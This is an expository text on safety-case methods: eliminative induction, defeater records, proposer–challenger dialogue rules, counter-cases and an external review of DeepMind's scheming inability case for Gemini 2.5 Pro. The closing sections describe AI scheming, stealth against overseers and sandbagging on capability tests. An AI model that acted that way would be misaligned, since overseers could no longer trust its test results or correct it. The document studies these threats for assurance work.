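### Counting the doubts removed

Some engineers build the whole case out of defeaters. They call this eliminative argumentation and trace it to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 testing a general rule by trying to rule out the ways it could fail. For a pump, they list reasons it might be unsafe and try to remove each one, rather than collecting support for "the pump is safe". In Assurance 2.0 they can do this by attaching the exact defeater "the pump is unsafe" to the top claim and refuting it.

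Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, turned this into a measure of confidence. If a safety team has identified *n* reasons to doubt a claim and eliminated *i* of them, its confidence in the claim is *i*|*n*, read as "*i* out of *n*". Evidence counts only if it removes a doubt, so a 501st bench run under the same conditions as the first 500 would not increase confidence.

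Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, apply the measure to the keypad of a medical device and the claim that its markings are unambiguous. Two items of evidence support the claim: a design review found no ambiguities, and the usage logs showed no errors by users. They then list six ways in which this evidence could mislead:

- the experts reviewed an old version of the design;
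- the review process was deficient;
- the logs were inaccurate;
- there were too few trials to expose every ambiguity;
- the people in the trials were unlike the usual users;
- the conditions were unlike normal use.

The first four of the six doubts are treated as eliminated and the last two remain open, so confidence in the claim is 4|6. Simplifying this to 2|3 would wrongly imply that only one doubt remains. The score does not mean that the claim is 67% likely to be true.

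Bloomfield and colleagues cite reports that the method has been applied to real systems, including the machinery that protects the Large Hadron Collider. BlackBerry QNX, which sells an operating system for safety-related products, used eliminative induction for its 2018 certification after preparing earlier cases with GSN and a probabilistic model. The company says the method made the case more honest, but its earlier cases had also satisfied the auditors.

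This measure can make a quick review look more complete than a thorough one. Suppose two teams review the original pump case, before anyone has weighed the fluid. The first team spends an afternoon on it and thinks of three doubts: the report might concern a different model, a technician might have lost count of the runs, and the stopwatch might have been out of calibration. The team removes all three with a few phone calls and reports 3|3. The second team spends two weeks, finds the same three doubts and nine more, and removes nine of the twelve. It cannot rule out that the flow sensor reads low, that the drug drains through under gravity when the bag hangs high, or that nurses swap bags without resetting the pump. It reports 9|12.

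One team reviewing a pump raises three doubts and resolves all of them, while a second team reviewing the same pump raises twelve and resolves nine. The second team has resolved three times as many doubts, but a manager who reads the scores as percentages sees 100% for the first team and 75% for the second. The three doubts still open apply equally to the first team's review, but nobody on that team thought of them. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt", which a team can easily achieve by searching only briefly.

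Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein point out that *i*|*n* is not a fraction, so the manager should not have converted it to a percentage. This is fair, but 3|3 still means "total confidence" in their terms. In *Eliminative Induction* they add that the denominator "is not so interesting" and that readers should look at the doubts that remain. Doing so makes the comparison worse, since the first team has none and the second has three.

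Their better reply is that nobody can find every defeater, just as nobody can find every hazard. At some point people decide that they have dealt with enough doubts, and a written list lets others inspect that decision. A reviewer who sees the first team's three doubts can tell that none of them concerns what happens to a patient. The reply works if someone reads the list, but then the reader's judgement distinguishes the two reviews, and the score contributes nothing.

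Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, argues that the problems with using Baconian probability in assurance arguments began when engineers changed the meaning of its notation. The notation comes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who held that each field of inquiry has one agreed list of circumstances that might falsify a hypothesis, ordered from most to least threatening. To test whether bees recognise colours, for instance, Karl von Frisch also varied the shape and smell of their food source. Each test in Cohen's series keeps all the variations of the earlier tests and adds a new one, and a hypothesis's score is the last test it has passed. The score is a rank, like a place in a race, so adding or averaging scores makes no sense.

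Cohen's version would remove the first team's advantage. If engineers agreed on a list of twelve threats to the pump's claim, with the faulty sensor at the top, neither team would have passed the first test and both would score 0|12. Cohen considered simply counting the passed tests but rejected the idea, partly because one circumstance can matter more than several others together. Graydon recommends giving the engineers' count a different name and telling regulators that its validity still needs careful study. But Cohen's version is hard to apply here, because no agreed, ordered list of threats exists for a new kind of pump, let alone a new kind of AI system.

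Using ordinary probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby originally suggested estimating confidence in a claim by multiplying the confidence in everything beneath it. If the pump case has three branches and its assessors are 95% confident in each, the product is about 86%. If the makers delete the branch about gravity, it rises to about 90%, although the case is now weaker. Bloomfield and Rushby noticed this and pointed out that the shorter argument would no longer be deductive, so the makers would have to repair it and reassess their confidence. In August 2025 they stopped recommending the method for general use, in favour of newer ones that take account of the argument's structure. They also cite a study in which Graydon and Michael Holloway varied the examples given in twelve other proposals for calculating confidence and found that every proposal could give implausible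 results.

### What to write down

An outside reader can use a list of doubts only if each entry can be understood on its own. For *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers on safety cases and related kinds of documentation and found that engineers record defeaters inconsistently and without agreed standards. Several published defeaters were so general that they amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." From the literature and their own experience, they derived sixteen criteria for a good record and designed a one-page card that asks what, why, who, when, where and how.

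A card for the pump's flow sensor would include:

- **What:** the report on the 500 runs, the objection to it, and how the objection arose (a reviewer read the test procedure).
- **Why:** the reasoning behind the objection, the assumptions it makes, and how serious it would be.
- **Who:** the professional background of the people involved, and any software that helped, such as a language model.
- **When:** what would trigger the problem, perhaps months of wear on the sensor, and at which stage of the pump's life.
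- **Where:** the flow sensor, in pumps on hospital wards.
- **How:** the remedy (weighing the fluid), its limitations, and the risk that remains.

The card also has a version number, a date and a status, such as open, mitigated or residual. These are easy to neglect but matter later, because a doubt that the makers settled for one version of the pump may return when they change the sensor's supplier. The "why" entry matters most when the makers dismiss a doubt, since an auditor can then check their reasons. It also helps prevent frivolous objections, because a reviewer must give grounds before stopping the case.

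Gohar and colleagues filled in one card for a drone that combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The drone's safety case assumed that several sensors are more reliable than one. The card records that combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their errors, and that the proposed fix is not available on every airframe. They attach the doubt to claim G1.2 in the text but to claim C3.2, which is worded slightly differently, on the card. The mismatch is minor, but it shows how easily the link between a doubt and its target can break, even on a card designed to preserve it.

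The evidence for the cards so far consists of two worked examples and a public collection of twelve more. Gohar and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so it is unknown whether busy engineers would fill in the cards properly or whether reviewers would find more with them. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors leave out, misclassify or select defeaters to make a case look robust. Complete, well-written cards would not have helped the first pump team, because its problem was doubts it had never thought of.

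There is also disagreement about whether assessors should see the record. Bloomfield and colleagues quote a colleague, Shankar: "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". On that view, the assessor should receive a finished argument and judge it independently. The opposing view is that assessors want to know whether the developers considered contrary views, and will save time if their own questions are already answered. The supporting software for Assurance 2.0 can show or hide the defeaters, so an assessor could read the case without them, write down any doubts, and then open the developers' list. Any serious doubt that only the assessor had listed would be evidence of how hard the developers had looked.

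### Which doubts to investigate first

A thorough search of a large case can produce more defeaters than anyone has time to investigate. Barrett and colleagues, working on a safety case about AI and cyberattacks, therefore propose that developers prioritize them. Gohar and colleagues include severity and likelihood on each card for a similar reason.

One simple way to rank doubts, based on Ord and colleagues' formula for the risk from a flawed argument, is to multiply the chance that each doubt is right by the chance of harm if it is. For example, the second pump team might roughly estimate both chances for each of its three open doubts.

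| Doubt | Chance that it is right | Chance of a death if it is right | Product, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug drains through when the bag hangs high | 1% | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| The flow sensor reads low | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 50 |
| Nurses swap bags without resetting the pump | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

The least likely doubt ranks first because it would be the deadliest if true. The figures are guesses, and a different guess about gravity could move that doubt to the bottom. Hanging a bag on a taller stand takes ten minutes, while finding out what nurses do on a busy ward may take weeks of observation, so the team would probably test the bag height first even if it trusted none of the figures.

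## Rules for a dialogue between proposer and challenger

Ranking the doubts about a pump does not require anyone to answer them. Yuan and Kelly (2011), in *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering*, observed that safety reviews too often have nobody to challenge the argument. They looked for a remedy in dialogue games, which are rules for fair argument written by philosophers. The rules determine which moves each party may make, which replies count, and what each party has committed to so far. *Computer-assisted safety argument review* (Yuan, Kelly and Xu, 2015) contains such a game for safety cases.

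### Why the two parties need different moves

The philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe sort dialogues into six types, according to what the participants know and want. In persuasion, one party tries to get the other to accept a statement. In information-seeking, one party asks a question that the other can presumably answer. The other four are inquiry (a joint search for an answer nobody has), negotiation over limited resources, deliberation about what to do, and eristic dialogue, in which people air grievances.

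A safety review needs both persuasion and information-seeking. The proposer wants the challenger to accept the pump case, and the challenger wants the proposer to accept that the case has a weakness. But the challenger usually knows much less about the pump, and cannot object to the flow sensor before learning that the technicians read the dose from it. Two of the older dialogue games that Yuan, Kelly and Xu studied allowed only yes-or-no questions, so a challenger would have to guess how the technicians measure the dose and ask about each guess. Their own model also allows open questions.

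A review can also turn into a negotiation. The challenger might drop the objection about the low battery in return for a promise to replace the sensor. The two would then agree, but the pump would be no safer on a low battery than before. The model has no move for bargaining, but the parties could still bargain outside the dialogue.

In this asymmetric model, the proposer builds the argument and answers criticism, while the challenger (the "reviewer" in the paper) only criticises. This keeps the burden of proof on the people who want approval. If both sides had the same moves, the pump's makers could answer "Why do 500 bench runs show this?" with "Why do you doubt it?", and the challenger would then have to prove that the pump is dangerous.

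The arrangement disadvantages the proposer in other ways. Only the proposer's statements are recorded as commitments, so a challenger can call the tests too gentle in one round and unrealistically harsh in the next without having to explain the contradiction. The proposer also has no move for requesting the evidence behind a challenger's objection.

### Three phases and two records

In the initiation phase, the proposer sets out the case in GSN, adding claims, strategies, evidence, context, assumptions and justifications one at a time. Each element goes into the proposer's commitment store, a list of everything the proposer currently asserts. The store starts empty, and only the proposer can add or remove elements.

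In the review phase, the challenger attaches criticisms to elements of the case. These go into a second record, the review model, which keeps each exchange as a thread. Only the challenger can open a thread, but both parties can read and extend it. The challenger has six moves, and each allows only certain replies.

| Challenger's move | Example from the pump case | Replies open to the proposer |
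|---|---|---|
| Counter-argument | "The pump does exceed its maximum, because one overran on a ward last month" | Withdraw the claim, or defend it with another claim or a justification |
| Resolution demand | "You say that the trials matched ward conditions and that every run used mains power. Please resolve this" | Withdraw one of the two statements, or explain how both can stand |
| Challenge | "Why does the interlock work as designed?" | Give a claim or justification, or withdraw |
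| Question | "Is it the case that the trials matched ward conditions?" | Yes, no, or withdraw |
| Request for clarification | "Please clarify what 'set maximum' means for a child" | Supply a claim, some context or an assumption |
| Comment | "The test report omits the software version" | Almost anything, including another comment |

In the revision phase, the proposer replies and repairs the case. "I withdraw that" and "I do not know" count as the same move, which removes the statement from the store. A proposer who cannot say whether the trials matched ward conditions can therefore no longer rely on the claim that they did.

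Before ending a turn, the proposer must respond to everything in the review model and ensure that every path through the diagram still ends in at least one item of evidence. The case then goes back to the challenger for another round. The dialogue stops when the challenger accepts or rejects the argument, or when the proposer withdraws it. The parties may also agree on a maximum number of rounds. The aim is for both to accept the argument, but the dialogue rules do not specify what happens if they still disagree at the limit.

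The rules also limit which moves the challenger can make against each type of element. The challenger can put a counter-argument only to a claim, and can ask "why?" about a claim, a strategy, an item of evidence or a link between two elements. The challenger can respond to assumptions, justifications and context only with questions, requests for clarification and comments. A proposer could therefore try to protect the weakest claim by labelling it an assumption, but the challenger can ask whether the assumption is true. If the proposer says yes, the assumption becomes a claim, and the challenger can then ask "why?" or put a counter-argument to it.

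### Critical questions

These rules govern how a challenger may object but do not help the challenger think of an objection. To help with that, Yuan and Kelly used argument schemes, which are common patterns of reasoning that are often good but can fail in known ways. Each scheme comes with critical questions about those failures. In Walton's scheme for expert opinion, for example, someone concludes that a statement is plausibly true because an expert said so. The critical questions are how credible the expert is, whether the statement falls within the expert's field, what exactly the expert said, whether the expert is personally reliable, whether other experts agree, and what evidence the expert had.

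Yuan and Kelly list ten argument schemes for computer system safety. One is the argument from hazard avoidance, which concludes that a system is acceptably safe because the developers have dealt with every identified hazard. Its first critical question is whether the list of hazards is complete. In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm. Because braking in the air is dangerous, the aircraft had a system that kept the brakes off until both main wheels were down. A crosswind had tilted the aircraft onto one wheel, so the brakes did not work for about nine seconds, and the aircraft ran off the runway and burned. Yuan and Kelly attribute the accident to a hazard that nobody had identified.

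In another scheme, the proposer argues that a component is reliable because it has a backup. The challenger should ask whether the engineers designed the backup differently from the component. On the Ariane 5 rocket, the backup software was a copy of the main software and failed in the same way.

A challenger has to recognise which argument scheme the proposer is using to know which questions to ask. Yuan and Kelly give separate schemes for verification testing, which compares a product with its specification, and validation testing, which examines how it works in operation. Only the validation scheme includes a question about how closely the tests match real use. A challenger who classifies the pump's 500 runs as verification is prompted to ask only how rigorous the tests were and whether the technicians carried them out properly, and may never raise the problem of the battery dying on the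 ward.

### Hazard H73 as a dialogue

Yuan and Kelly's most detailed example comes from the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft XV230. As Haddon-Cave (2017) explained in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, fuel leaked and caught fire on an exposed hot pipe. The safety case had listed that danger as hazard H73. Yuan and Kelly reconstruct the reasoning about it in three steps:

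- in-service data put past fuel system leakage at between one in ten million and one in a million;
- the scale in use calls a rate in that range "Improbable";
- therefore the potential for fuel system leakage is Improbable.

Yuan and Kelly call this pattern the argument from historical data. Its five critical questions ask whether the source is credible, whether other sources agree with it, whether the number is labelled correctly, whether the past is a guide to the future, and whether anything has changed since. For most of these questions, they supply a matching criticism from *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official report. An imaginary challenger could have used them as follows under the 2015 rules.

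The proposer enters the claim that leakage is Improbable, with the in-service data as evidence and the scale as context. The challenger asks the proposer to clarify what the data cover. The proposer replies that they come from the incident database and adds, as an assumption, that the database records every leak. In the next round, the challenger asks whether it does. One of the review's criticisms was that the database might not capture all minor leaks.

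Suppose the challenger asks whether the database records every leak. If the proposer says yes, that assumption becomes a claim that needs its own evidence. If the proposer does not know, the proposer must drop the assumption, and the challenger can ask why the data support the claim without it. If the proposer says no, the case relies on a leakage rate from a database that the proposer admits misses leaks, and the challenger can demand that the proposer resolve the conflict. The proposer could reply that minor leaks cannot feed a fire, which is a claim engineers can investigate.

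The challenger can make a counter-argument. According to the review, the staff who serviced the Nimrods estimated that fuel couplings leaked far more often than generic data for the MRA4, a planned successor, suggested. Yuan and Kelly give no unit for the leakage rate, but aircraft engineers usually state such rates per flying hour. If so, an imaginary fleet of 15 aircraft, each flying 500 hours a year, would average one leak every 133 years even at the upper end of the range, so a mechanic who remembers two leaks has good grounds for objecting.

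The challenger can also attack the link between the data and the claim. Engineers had modified the Nimrod to refuel in flight, and the challenger could ask why records from before that change should predict leaks after it. The proposer must reply to all of these challenges before ending the turn. If the replies remove the data from the store, the claim has no evidence, and the proposer must find some or withdraw the claim.

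The review's account of H73 is more complicated than Yuan and Kelly's. Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes H73 as a fire hazard around a hot air duct that the contractor, BAE Systems, had not properly assessed and had left "Open" and "Unclassified". But Army Technology reported that the leader of the project team that worked on the hazard analysis with BAE Systems said the explosion risk had been graded "improbable" and should have been graded higher. The two accounts may describe different stages of the work, or the team leader may have been referring to the risk estimate and the summary to the status of the hazard as a whole.

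If H73 had been an open hazard, a simpler rule would have applied. The claim that it was under control would have had no finished analysis to support it, so the proposer would have had to supply evidence or delete the claim before ending the first turn. But the rule does not test the quality of evidence, and the quickest way to comply would have been to cite the incident database.

The five questions are also too narrow, because they all concern how often fuel leaks. None covers why fuel couplings were in the same compartment as a hot air pipe, an arrangement the project leader called a "fundamental design flaw". The scheme for hazard avoidance does better here because it includes the question of whether the developers have adequately controlled each hazard.

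Yuan and Kelly suggest that the critical questions might have prevented the accident. But they wrote the example knowing the inquiry's criticisms, so it cannot show whether a reviewer before the accident would have asked the same questions, or whether anyone would have acted on the answers.

### Trials of the DiaSAR software

Yuan and colleagues at the University of York built the 2015 model into a program called DiaSAR. The proposer and the challenger log in separately, and the program emails each when it is their turn. Its menus offer only the permitted moves. The program went through three versions, and four safety engineers and two experts in human–computer interaction evaluated the first.

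In the last round, two safety engineers each spent about an hour with the third version. They created a safety case and took it through a complete review, playing both proposer and challenger, and could ask for help. Both finished without difficulty and liked the program, one for how clearly it displayed the state of the dialogue and the other for keeping the history. Two more experts in human–computer interaction worked through five small tasks without being able to ask questions, explored the program for ten minutes and filled in a questionnaire. On a scale from 0 to 5, every criterion scored between 4 and 5, with an average of 4.3.

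These results are about ease of use. The study did not measure how many planted flaws participants could find in a safety case, or compare DiaSAR with an ordinary review meeting. Each engineer played both sides, so neither faced an opponent. Yuan, Kelly and Xu describe the results as positive evidence of usability, which is fair for so small a group, and they planned a larger usability study.

The participants also found a weakness in the model. When a proposer withdraws an element, other claims may lose their only support, but the program did not highlight them. The participants wanted the program to show which elements a withdrawal affects and to allow more than one proposer and challenger in a review.

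### What the rules can prevent

The clearest gain is that a proposer cannot ignore a challenge. The pump's makers cannot hand the case back until they have responded, and the thread keeps their response for later readers. The commitment store also makes it harder to change a claim unnoticed. If the makers assert that the pump never exceeds its maximum and later say that it may do so when the battery is low, the challenger can point to both statements and demand that the makers drop one or reconcile the two.

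The review model records only changes that respond to a criticism, so it does not fully protect against shifting claims. If a proposer quietly rewrites a claim that nobody has questioned, the challenger has to compare versions to notice.

The rules also require the proposer to reply, but the reply doesn't have to be adequate. Any reply removes the challenger's mark from the diagram, so if the reply was evasive, the challenger has to raise the point again. In Assurance 2.0, by contrast, a defeater blocks the claim for as long as it stays open. The dialogue model also has no judge who could order a proper answer, as a court can when a witness dodges a question in cross-examination.

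A program could catch some bad reasoning by its form. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues propose translating each element of a case into formal logic and searching for known fallacies. If the pump's makers argued that the pump is safe because its motor, sensor and software are each safe, the program would look for a statement that these parts do not interact dangerously, and report a fallacy if it was missing. It could not tell whether the statement was true, so the makers could pass the check by adding it even if it were false.

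The challenger still needs domain knowledge, because a list of six moves will not help someone who has never worked on a ward to identify hazards there. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues concede that the quality of a review depends largely on the reviewer's "strategic wisdom and expertise".

Limited time is an equally serious problem. A challenger who has one eight-hour day to review a case with 400 elements can spend only 72 seconds on each. A hostile challenger can stall a sound case by asking "Why?" as easily as by presenting a defeater. A proposer can also wear down the challenger by answering each objection with ten new claims to read.

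In the 2015 model a challenger may reject the argument, but in the paper's description of DiaSAR the rounds continue until the challenger has fully accepted it. After six rounds, a challenger may accept the case because that is the easiest way to finish. The program colours an accepted element green whether the challenger was convinced or worn out.

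## Counter-cases and outside reviews of AI safety cases

A counter-case is a full argument, with its own evidence, for the opposite of a claim in the safety case. A counter-case against the infusion pump would conclude that the pump sometimes delivers more than the set maximum dose. A challenger who instead answers the safety case element by element lets the proposer choose which issues to discuss.

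### Building a counter-case

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest starting from the safety case. The challenger takes each doubt that the makers say they have settled and asserts it as a claim, then treats the makers' own claims as objections to overcome. Suppose the makers recorded the doubt that the drug drains past a stopped motor when the bag hangs high, and settled it by printing a maximum height in the manual. The challenger needs three claims to show that patients still get overdoses this way:

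- nurses hang bags above the height in the manual;
- at that height, the drug flows while the motor is stopped;
- enough of it flows to exceed the maximum before anyone notices.

Observing a ward for a morning could provide evidence for the first claim, and a test with a tall stand and some scales could provide evidence for the second. The makers can dispute the third claim by pointing out that an alarm sounds whenever the motor stops, so the challenger also needs evidence about how often nurses silence the alarm.

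A list of doubts might include both the high bag and the silenced alarm, and a team ranking them one at a time could accept each as minor. In the counter-case, they affect the same patient, and the silenced alarm removes the protection against the high bag. Building a counter-case can also weaken the challenger's position, for example by showing that the drug drains too slowly to matter. Under Yuan and colleagues' dialogue rules, only the proposer makes commitments, but a challenger who writes a counter-case has to make claims that the makers can attack.

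Bloomfield and Rushby note that a counter-case needs only one strong defeater, just as someone attacking a computer network needs only one weakness. Suppose the makers' case depends on six claims, and they think each is 95% likely to be true. The challenger offers six ways for the case to fail, and thinks each is only 25% likely to be right. If the six are independent on both sides, the makers' chance that every claim is true and the challenger's chance that at least one objection is right are

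$$0.95^6 \approx 0.74 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-0.75^6 \approx 0.82.$$

The case can't be both 74% likely to hold and 82% likely to fail, even though neither side's judgement of any single item is outlandish. An assessor who heard only the challenger might reject the case because of six objections that are each probably wrong. Objections from one team usually overlap, which lowers the 82% estimate.

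One defeater is also enough only if it contradicts the claim, as a reproducible overdose does. Removing the makers' evidence doesn't prove the counter-case.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a different team build the counter-case, since its viewpoint might produce unexpected defeaters. But they warn that a wholly independent team may build an argument so unlike the original that the doubts it raises are irrelevant. For instance, the team might criticize a pump's performance in an ambulance when the makers claim only that it is safe on a ward. They also think arguing for several related claims, such as safety in a different environment, may be more useful than arguing for the exact opposite of the top claim.

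A counter-case is similar to a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous. An influential early paper on AI safety cases suggested reviewing risk cases alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have already reviewed risk cases and rejected them. They add that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. If the ministry rejected risk cases as a replacement, its decision is weak evidence against using a counter-case as a supplement.

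### An assessor who writes a second safety case

An assessor can write an independent argument without taking the opposite side. Gao, Karpati and colleagues (2023) did this in *Safety Argumentation for a Nuclear Reactor Protection System*, using documents from an application to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for the APR1400 reactor design. An expert familiar with US nuclear rules helped them. The protection system is the equipment that starts an emergency shutdown, known as a trip.

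An applicant would claim that the protection system is adequately safe, perhaps because the requirements describe a safe system, the manufactured system meets them, and any behaviour the requirements do not cover is justified. The assessor's narrower top claim is that no credible failure in the systems that feed signals to the protection system will make it miss a trip because of its design.

This claim spans the applicant's first two branches, so the assessor can check whether they connect. For example, the requirements might assume that a broken sensor reads zero, and the manufacturer might prove that the system responds correctly to a zero. Both branches would look complete, but nobody would have checked whether the plant's sensors read zero when they break.

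Gao and colleagues split the assessor's claim into one part about design and another about operation and maintenance. They divide design failures into single random failures, failures that can affect several parts at once (such as a fire or a design error), and everything else. For random failures, the assessor asks whether the engineers identified each failure, characterised it correctly, and dealt with it. Each answer needs evidence that the method was suitable and a record of how the engineers applied it.

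The division helps show where an argument went wrong. At Fukushima, the tsunami hazard was known and the plant had a seawall. The mistake was in characterising the hazard, because the waves reached 13 to 14 metres, too high for the wall.

This second argument is not a counter-case, since its author is still trying to show that the reactor is safe, so confirmation bias can affect it too. Gao and colleagues warn that the bias often arises when people break a claim down into smaller ones and then look for evidence to support them. The protection against it comes from asking a question that the applicant did not choose. Gao and colleagues present extracts from a partial argument and report no defect that it revealed in the application, so the method's value in finding doubts remains untested.

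### The scheming inability case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The researchers argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities to cause severe harm by scheming, even if its goals were bad.

Their argument uses two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without the people in charge noticing, and situational awareness is knowledge of one's own circumstances and the ability to use it. Writing *H* for severe harm, *S* for stealth at the level of the best humans and *A* for basic situational awareness, the reasoning is:

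$$H \Rightarrow (S \wedge A), \qquad \neg S \vee \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H.$$

The argument is that severe harm requires both abilities and the model lacks at least one, so it cannot cause severe harm. The developer supported the first premise with published literature and its own threat analysis, and the second with tests of the model. The argument is valid, so a challenger has to dispute a premise or show that the conclusion doesn't mean what a reader would think.

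*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six outsiders, each working about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had very limited contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the safety case's top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and used Assurance 2.0 to organise their work. One reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, devised that method with John Rushby, so the reviewers' praise for it is not independent.

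The reviewers found the case unusually explicit about its structure and possible defeaters, and they commended the developer for publishing its tests.

### What each step of the review found

After studying the method, each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. Their notes contained many of the points that the later work developed, and they could see that the case was incomplete. How much each reviewer noticed depended on their experience with AI, AI testing and safety assurance. When the team returned to the notes at the end, it found a few significant doubts that nobody had pursued. One was that the case treats scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, though the ability might be partial.

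A few days of independent reading may have produced a large share of the value. The reviewers don't give a count, and they didn't compare their reading with that of people who weren't required to refute the case.

The reviewers next tried to establish the purpose of the safety case. The developer cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public summary of the model, but later described the approach to misalignment as exploratory in a company framework. The reviewers listed 14 possible purposes, from supporting a release decision to encouraging feedback, and could not tell whether the case had influenced the decision to deploy the model. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. If it was a research exercise, the missing hazard log is a minor fault, but many of their criticisms of its reasoning still apply.

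The top claim was also too broad. In the diagram, it was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", while the text mostly covered severe harm through scheming and the abstract used the phrase "almost certainly incapable". The reviewers had to set their own threshold for severe harm, which was more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

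To decide what system the safety case was about, the reviewers drew a model of it with eleven components, including the software that gives the AI tools, its memory, its monitors and the people who approve its work. They concluded that the developer had tested only one of these, the language model itself. "Only" is slightly too strong, since some tests ran the model as an agent on a computer, and the reviewers write "mainly" elsewhere. Their broader point stands, because the developer's claim is about what could happen in use, which depends on all eleven components.

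The team then brainstormed routes to severe harm and worked out four in detail. Some needed neither stealth nor situational awareness because they began with an employee's mistake, such as giving the system more permissions than a task required. These support an objection to the wording of the top claim more than one to the reasoning about scheming. The routes also helped the reviewers decide how much rigour to demand. Like car engineers classifying a hazard, the reviewers considered how severe the harm would be, how exposed people were to it, and how easily someone could control it. They concluded that the case needed very strong support.

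Two reviewers checked the logic, each taking one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's work. They published 20 defeaters and labelled ten of them as already noted by the developer, Google DeepMind. Its researchers had written, for example, that their tests might be too specific and that their human comparison groups were small. The ten new defeaters mostly concern the breadth of the top claim, whether severe harm requires both abilities, and differences between the tested model and the working system.

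The ten issues the developer had not named are better evidence that outside review adds something than the total of 20, though a second cooperative reader might have found some of them. The reviewers still object that the developer named the other ten without resolving them or explaining why the remaining risk was acceptable.

The reviewers objected to the "or" in the second premise and recommended showing that the model lacks both abilities. This objection depends on their doubts about the first premise, because if severe harm requires both abilities, showing that the model lacks one is enough.

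### Counter-examples from 2012 and 2024

To support the first premise, the developer claimed that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers looked for cases in which people had caused severe harm without hiding anything.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a change that somebody had the authority to make.

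Some of the reviewers' examples are weaker than others. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of their own $1 billion threshold for severity. They put CrowdStrike's cost to the UK economy at $2 billion or more, citing an article whose headline is that it "could" cost up to £2.3 billion. That would pass the threshold, but it is an estimate.

A defender of the case could also reply that both were accidents, whereas the developer was writing about deliberate sabotage. This reply only partly succeeds, because a harmful update that gets past the controls by accident still shows that they can miss harmful changes, though it doesn't show how often they would miss deliberate ones.

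The reviewers then read the literature that the developer had cited and found problems with the evidence that further tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro could not have revealed. A box in the diagram gave "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for the claim about human oversight, but the text contained only a short paragraph drawing the analogy. Another box cited expert consensus that severe harm requires basic situational awareness. One of its two sources supported the claim that deliberate scheming requires some awareness but did not specify how much, and the other also discussed alignment failures that require none.

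### Weighing the tests

Two reviewers then judged how strongly the test results favoured each claim over its opposite, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. They gave their judgements in words instead of numbers, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the developer's tasks | Moderate |
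| It lacks the stealth that would matter in use | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the aware behaviour that the tasks measure | Moderate |
| It lacks the situational awareness that would matter in use | Weak |

In each pair, the claim about the test has stronger support than the claim about the real world. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on a single task, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support.

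The pair who did this work valued the process because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but called the outputs "not directly useful" and recommended the step only if time permits. The close reading did help, though, because the overlap between the tests became part of a counter-case. The team skipped the method's steps for checking external theories, because the case cited none, and for estimating confidence, which seemed pointless for an argument with so many open defeaters.

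### Three counter-cases

The first counter-case is that the developer's tests cannot establish that the model lacks the two abilities. It has six supporting arguments, any one of which would be enough if it were strong enough. One is that the model could be sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on the tests. The developer acknowledged this possibility but gave no reason to rule it out. The reviewers consider the developer's reasoning circular, because the safety case has to assume that the model lacks the abilities in order to trust the tests for them.

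Another of the six objections is that testing can show only so much about a system whose workings nobody can inspect. Systems that could cause severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion. By a standard statistical rule, showing this with 95% confidence requires about three billion trials without a failure, which would take 95 years at one trial per second. This is a strong objection, but it applies to every safety case that relies mainly on tests, so it doesn't help to distinguish careful testing from careless testing.

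In the second counter-case, the reviewers object to the reliance on human oversight because the developer did not describe it in practical terms. They also find the comparison with employees weak, since AI systems can work faster and produce more than people can realistically review. In the third, they argue that product tests alone cannot justify a high-stakes deployment. Aviation and nuclear regulators also examine the organisation, including how it controls changes and whether its staff are competent.

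The reviewers describe their three counter-cases as "structured defeaters", meaning arguments that the developer has not yet justified its conclusion. None is a counter-case in the strict sense of an argument for the opposite of the top claim, because the reviewers do not try to show that severe harm will occur. A structured defeater is easier to make, and is probably the right kind of argument for people who could not see how Google DeepMind used and supervised the model inside the company.

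### What the reviewers could not settle

A developer may have done safety work without publishing it. The reviewers found no hazard log, no target for acceptable risk and no full description of the oversight, but they acknowledged that they would not have seen these documents if they existed. Some of the gaps they list are therefore in what Google DeepMind published rather than in its safety work, and only someone inside the company could say how many. The reviewers also could not run the tests, read logs of the model's activity or watch the monitors in operation.

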